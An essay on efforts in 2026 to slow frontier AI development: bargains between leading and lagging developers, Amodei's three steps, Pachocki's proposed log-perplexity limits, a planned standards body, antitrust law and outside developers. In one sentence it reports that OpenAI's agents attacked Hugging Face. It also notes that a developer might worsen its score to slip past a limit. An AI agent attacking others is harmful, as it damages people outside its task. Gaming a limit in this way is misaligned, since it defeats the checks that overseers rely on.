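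The laggard might take the discoveries and keep racing. If the discoveries raised its chance of winning to 40%, it could expect at least 0.7 × 40 = 28, which is more than 18. The leader would therefore need inspections and should share its discoveries in instalments. It should also choose discoveries that are useful but don't help anyone build the dangerous system, such as a new drug rather than the model that found it.

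The leader has to offer more as the laggard catches up. If the two were level, the laggard could expect 35 from racing and would want discoveries worth at least 39. A leader that plans to offer such a bargain should therefore do so early, though it may see little need to while it is far ahead. If there are several laggards, it has to compensate each of them, much as Krier's tree lover has to pay everyone with an axe.

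### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough. His two reasons were that AI systems were beginning to help build their own successors and that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face (summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved in the same way might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

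His first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

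The order makes sense because a limit on progress is of little use if nobody can check it. It also puts the step that slows developers down second, and Amodei acknowledges that some of it would need government support.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Mowshowitz notes that its prospectus says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines." A company has to be careful about what it promises investors, and Anthropic did later pause general releases. Still, the essay did not commit Anthropic to slowing down on its own.

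### A common limit

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also argued for slowing down. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". In November he proposed a way to specify where developers should stop.

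A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity measures how bad these predictions are, so a lower score is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.76 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 47%, and 0.69 means about 50%.

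Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding something better than reading a model's written reasoning.

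The score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the same text into more, smaller tokens makes each one easier to predict. The two models below predict the same 600-byte passage equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
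| Tokens in the passage | 130 | 182 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Total for the passage | 91 | 91 |
| Bits per byte | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A limit of 0.68 per token would stop B and let A continue. Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal yet. Manheim complained that a company acting in good faith wouldn't leave its competitors to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

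Microsoft avoided the problem because it divides text the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test passages. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested using bits per byte for comparisons with other companies. Anthropic may have been unable to publish its own figure before 14 December because American securities law restricts what a company can say after it first sells shares.

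A more serious weakness is that log-perplexity covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is much more advanced. Most of that progress came from later training, including the training that taught models to reason, and a limit on log-perplexity alone would have permitted all of it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, suspected that a developer could easily worsen its score while barely hurting the capabilities it cared about. Manheim thought most other measures would be easier to cheat. Stein-Perlman also objected that companies would keep finding better methods while they waited at the limit, and could leap ahead when it was lifted or when someone stole the methods. He preferred to cap the computing power companies use, which would slow research as well as the final training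 run but wouldn't account for methods that get more out of each chip.

### A standards body on paper

Someone would have to set the limits and update them. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the American government. He compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

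The government didn't take part. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected publicly. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Li Jia's Chinese-language report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes this account to people familiar with the talks who spoke to The Information.

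The body's planners had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and listed possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself.

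In late September the AI safety group was still a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, so it wasn't due in October even on their own schedule. The companies did sign the White House Accord that autumn, but it sets no common limit. At a meeting in December the signatories promised to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, according to Reuters.

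FINRA works because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so a broker it expels loses their livelihood. No such law would require developers to join the AI body, so a member could leave and carry on as before.

### What American antitrust law allows

Antitrust law protects competition, including competition to build better AI models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, but it doesn't stop a company such as Anthropic from deciding on its own to withhold a model, delay one or stop training.

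Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the justification, because such agreements so often hurt customers. The standard example is an agreement to limit output, such as five bakers agreeing to bake less bread. Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause in the same way, as an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

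Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might refuse to consider safety. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for customers, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

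Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI developers than with engineers, because an engineer's client can at least ask for a better bridge, while the victims of an AI disaster may never have bought anything from the developer. But a company's lawyers can't count on that leniency.

The law also discourages the inspections and fines that make an agreement work. If five developers promised to stop at a limit, admit inspectors and fine anyone who went past it, the inspection reports and list of fines would be strong evidence of an illegal agreement. Without inspections and fines, the developers would be safer in court but have much less reason to trust one another. Separate contracts with a single auditor are easier to defend, but a failure at one company would still halt work at another.

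There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's main car manufacturers, alleging that since the 1950s they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to clean up the air. They settled without admitting guilt. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could likewise slow the safety work they would otherwise have competed to do.

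Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies reached an agreement to slow down, and did so largely in public, when the other three companies' leaders endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

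Praising an essay does not amount to an agreement, and the sentence in Anthropic's prospectus ought to help its defence. But losing an antitrust case would be expensive, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their damages. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each, the companies would owe $360 million for every year it lasted. Companies may also avoid lawful cooperation if they can't be sure what the law allows.

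### The moat

Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

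Officials from both parties disliked the idea of an antitrust exemption, according to comments collected in a legal briefing on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said there was no AI exemption from existing law. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law had room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption, because the law doesn't prohibit it.

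Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse. Sam Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't think anyone needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. His reply answers the charge for OpenAI, but only for cooperation that is already legal.

The officials are probably right about most safety work. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as a malicious program's signature, because it reveals nothing about prices or plans. AI developers could share flaws, incidents and defensive techniques on the same terms. The briefing on Mondaq points out that this doesn't settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Amodei's second step and Pachocki's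 limits require that kind of coordination.

Critics are also partly right that a freeze would protect the leading companies from competition. Companies that already have a powerful model would lose less than a newcomer hoping to build one, because they could keep selling theirs. This objection would be weaker against a limit that let newcomers reach the leaders' level and stopped everyone there.

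The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them oppose an antitrust exemption but think official guidance would help. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a company's particular plan. One expert warned against weighing safety against lost competition at all, because the engineers' case may forbid it and every industry would soon argue that its own cause justified limiting competition.

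Guidance shows companies how federal agencies will act, but it does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. On 3 December it announced guidance on AI, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on how to judge a company's own compliance programme, a different subject from agreements between competitors.

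A law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. California took a step in this direction on 18 November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports recommendations that the state set baseline standards, order dangerous models shut down in an emergency, and have the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If these proposals became law, Meta would have to comply whether or not it supported industry standards.

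### Developers who stay outside

Meta signed the Accord, but Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's view that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The standards body's planners didn't expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of assessments. Some in the industry feared that open-model developers would be excluded from writing standards that might later apply to them.

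In November, a different group signed an international declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The signatories were Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta hadn't signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

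Outsiders limit how much time an agreement can gain. However sharply the members slow down, they gain only as much time as their lead over the fastest outsider. Suppose they are six months ahead and slow to half speed. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after a year. In that year the members make six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six extra months for safety work. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up after six months, and they have again gained six months.

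This assumes the outsider doesn't depend on the members. If it gets some of its progress from them, by distilling their models or reading their papers, it slows down when they do. If the members lead by L months and a share k of the outsider's progress comes from its own work, the time gained is L/k months.

| Share of progress that is the outsider's own | Time gained with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
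| All | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 8 months |
| Half | 12 months |
| A quarter | 24 months |

Amodei hopes that slowing down would gain an extra year or two. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly six months in cyber skills. For a lead that short to last a year or two, outsiders would have to depend on the companies that slow down for between half and three quarters of their progress. That is possible, given what American agencies allege about distillation, but nobody has measured how much outsiders depend on these companies. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, which would lengthen the lead directly.

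Chinese developers have no obvious reason to help with this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, a state newspaper, which compared the proposal to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper had a point, since Amodei calls in his essay for both a slowdown and measures to keep China behind. If American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows, a Chinese company gains nothing by joining and gets a chance to catch up if it stays out.

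Stafford and Trager's bargain would at least give a Chinese developer a reason to join. American developers could offer methods for monitoring and containing models, which would make a Chinese model safer even if its developer later broke the agreement. But some of these methods, such as those that keep a model to its instructions, also make the model more useful, so sharing them would help the recipient catch up. A developer that has already published a model's weights can bargain only with its next model.
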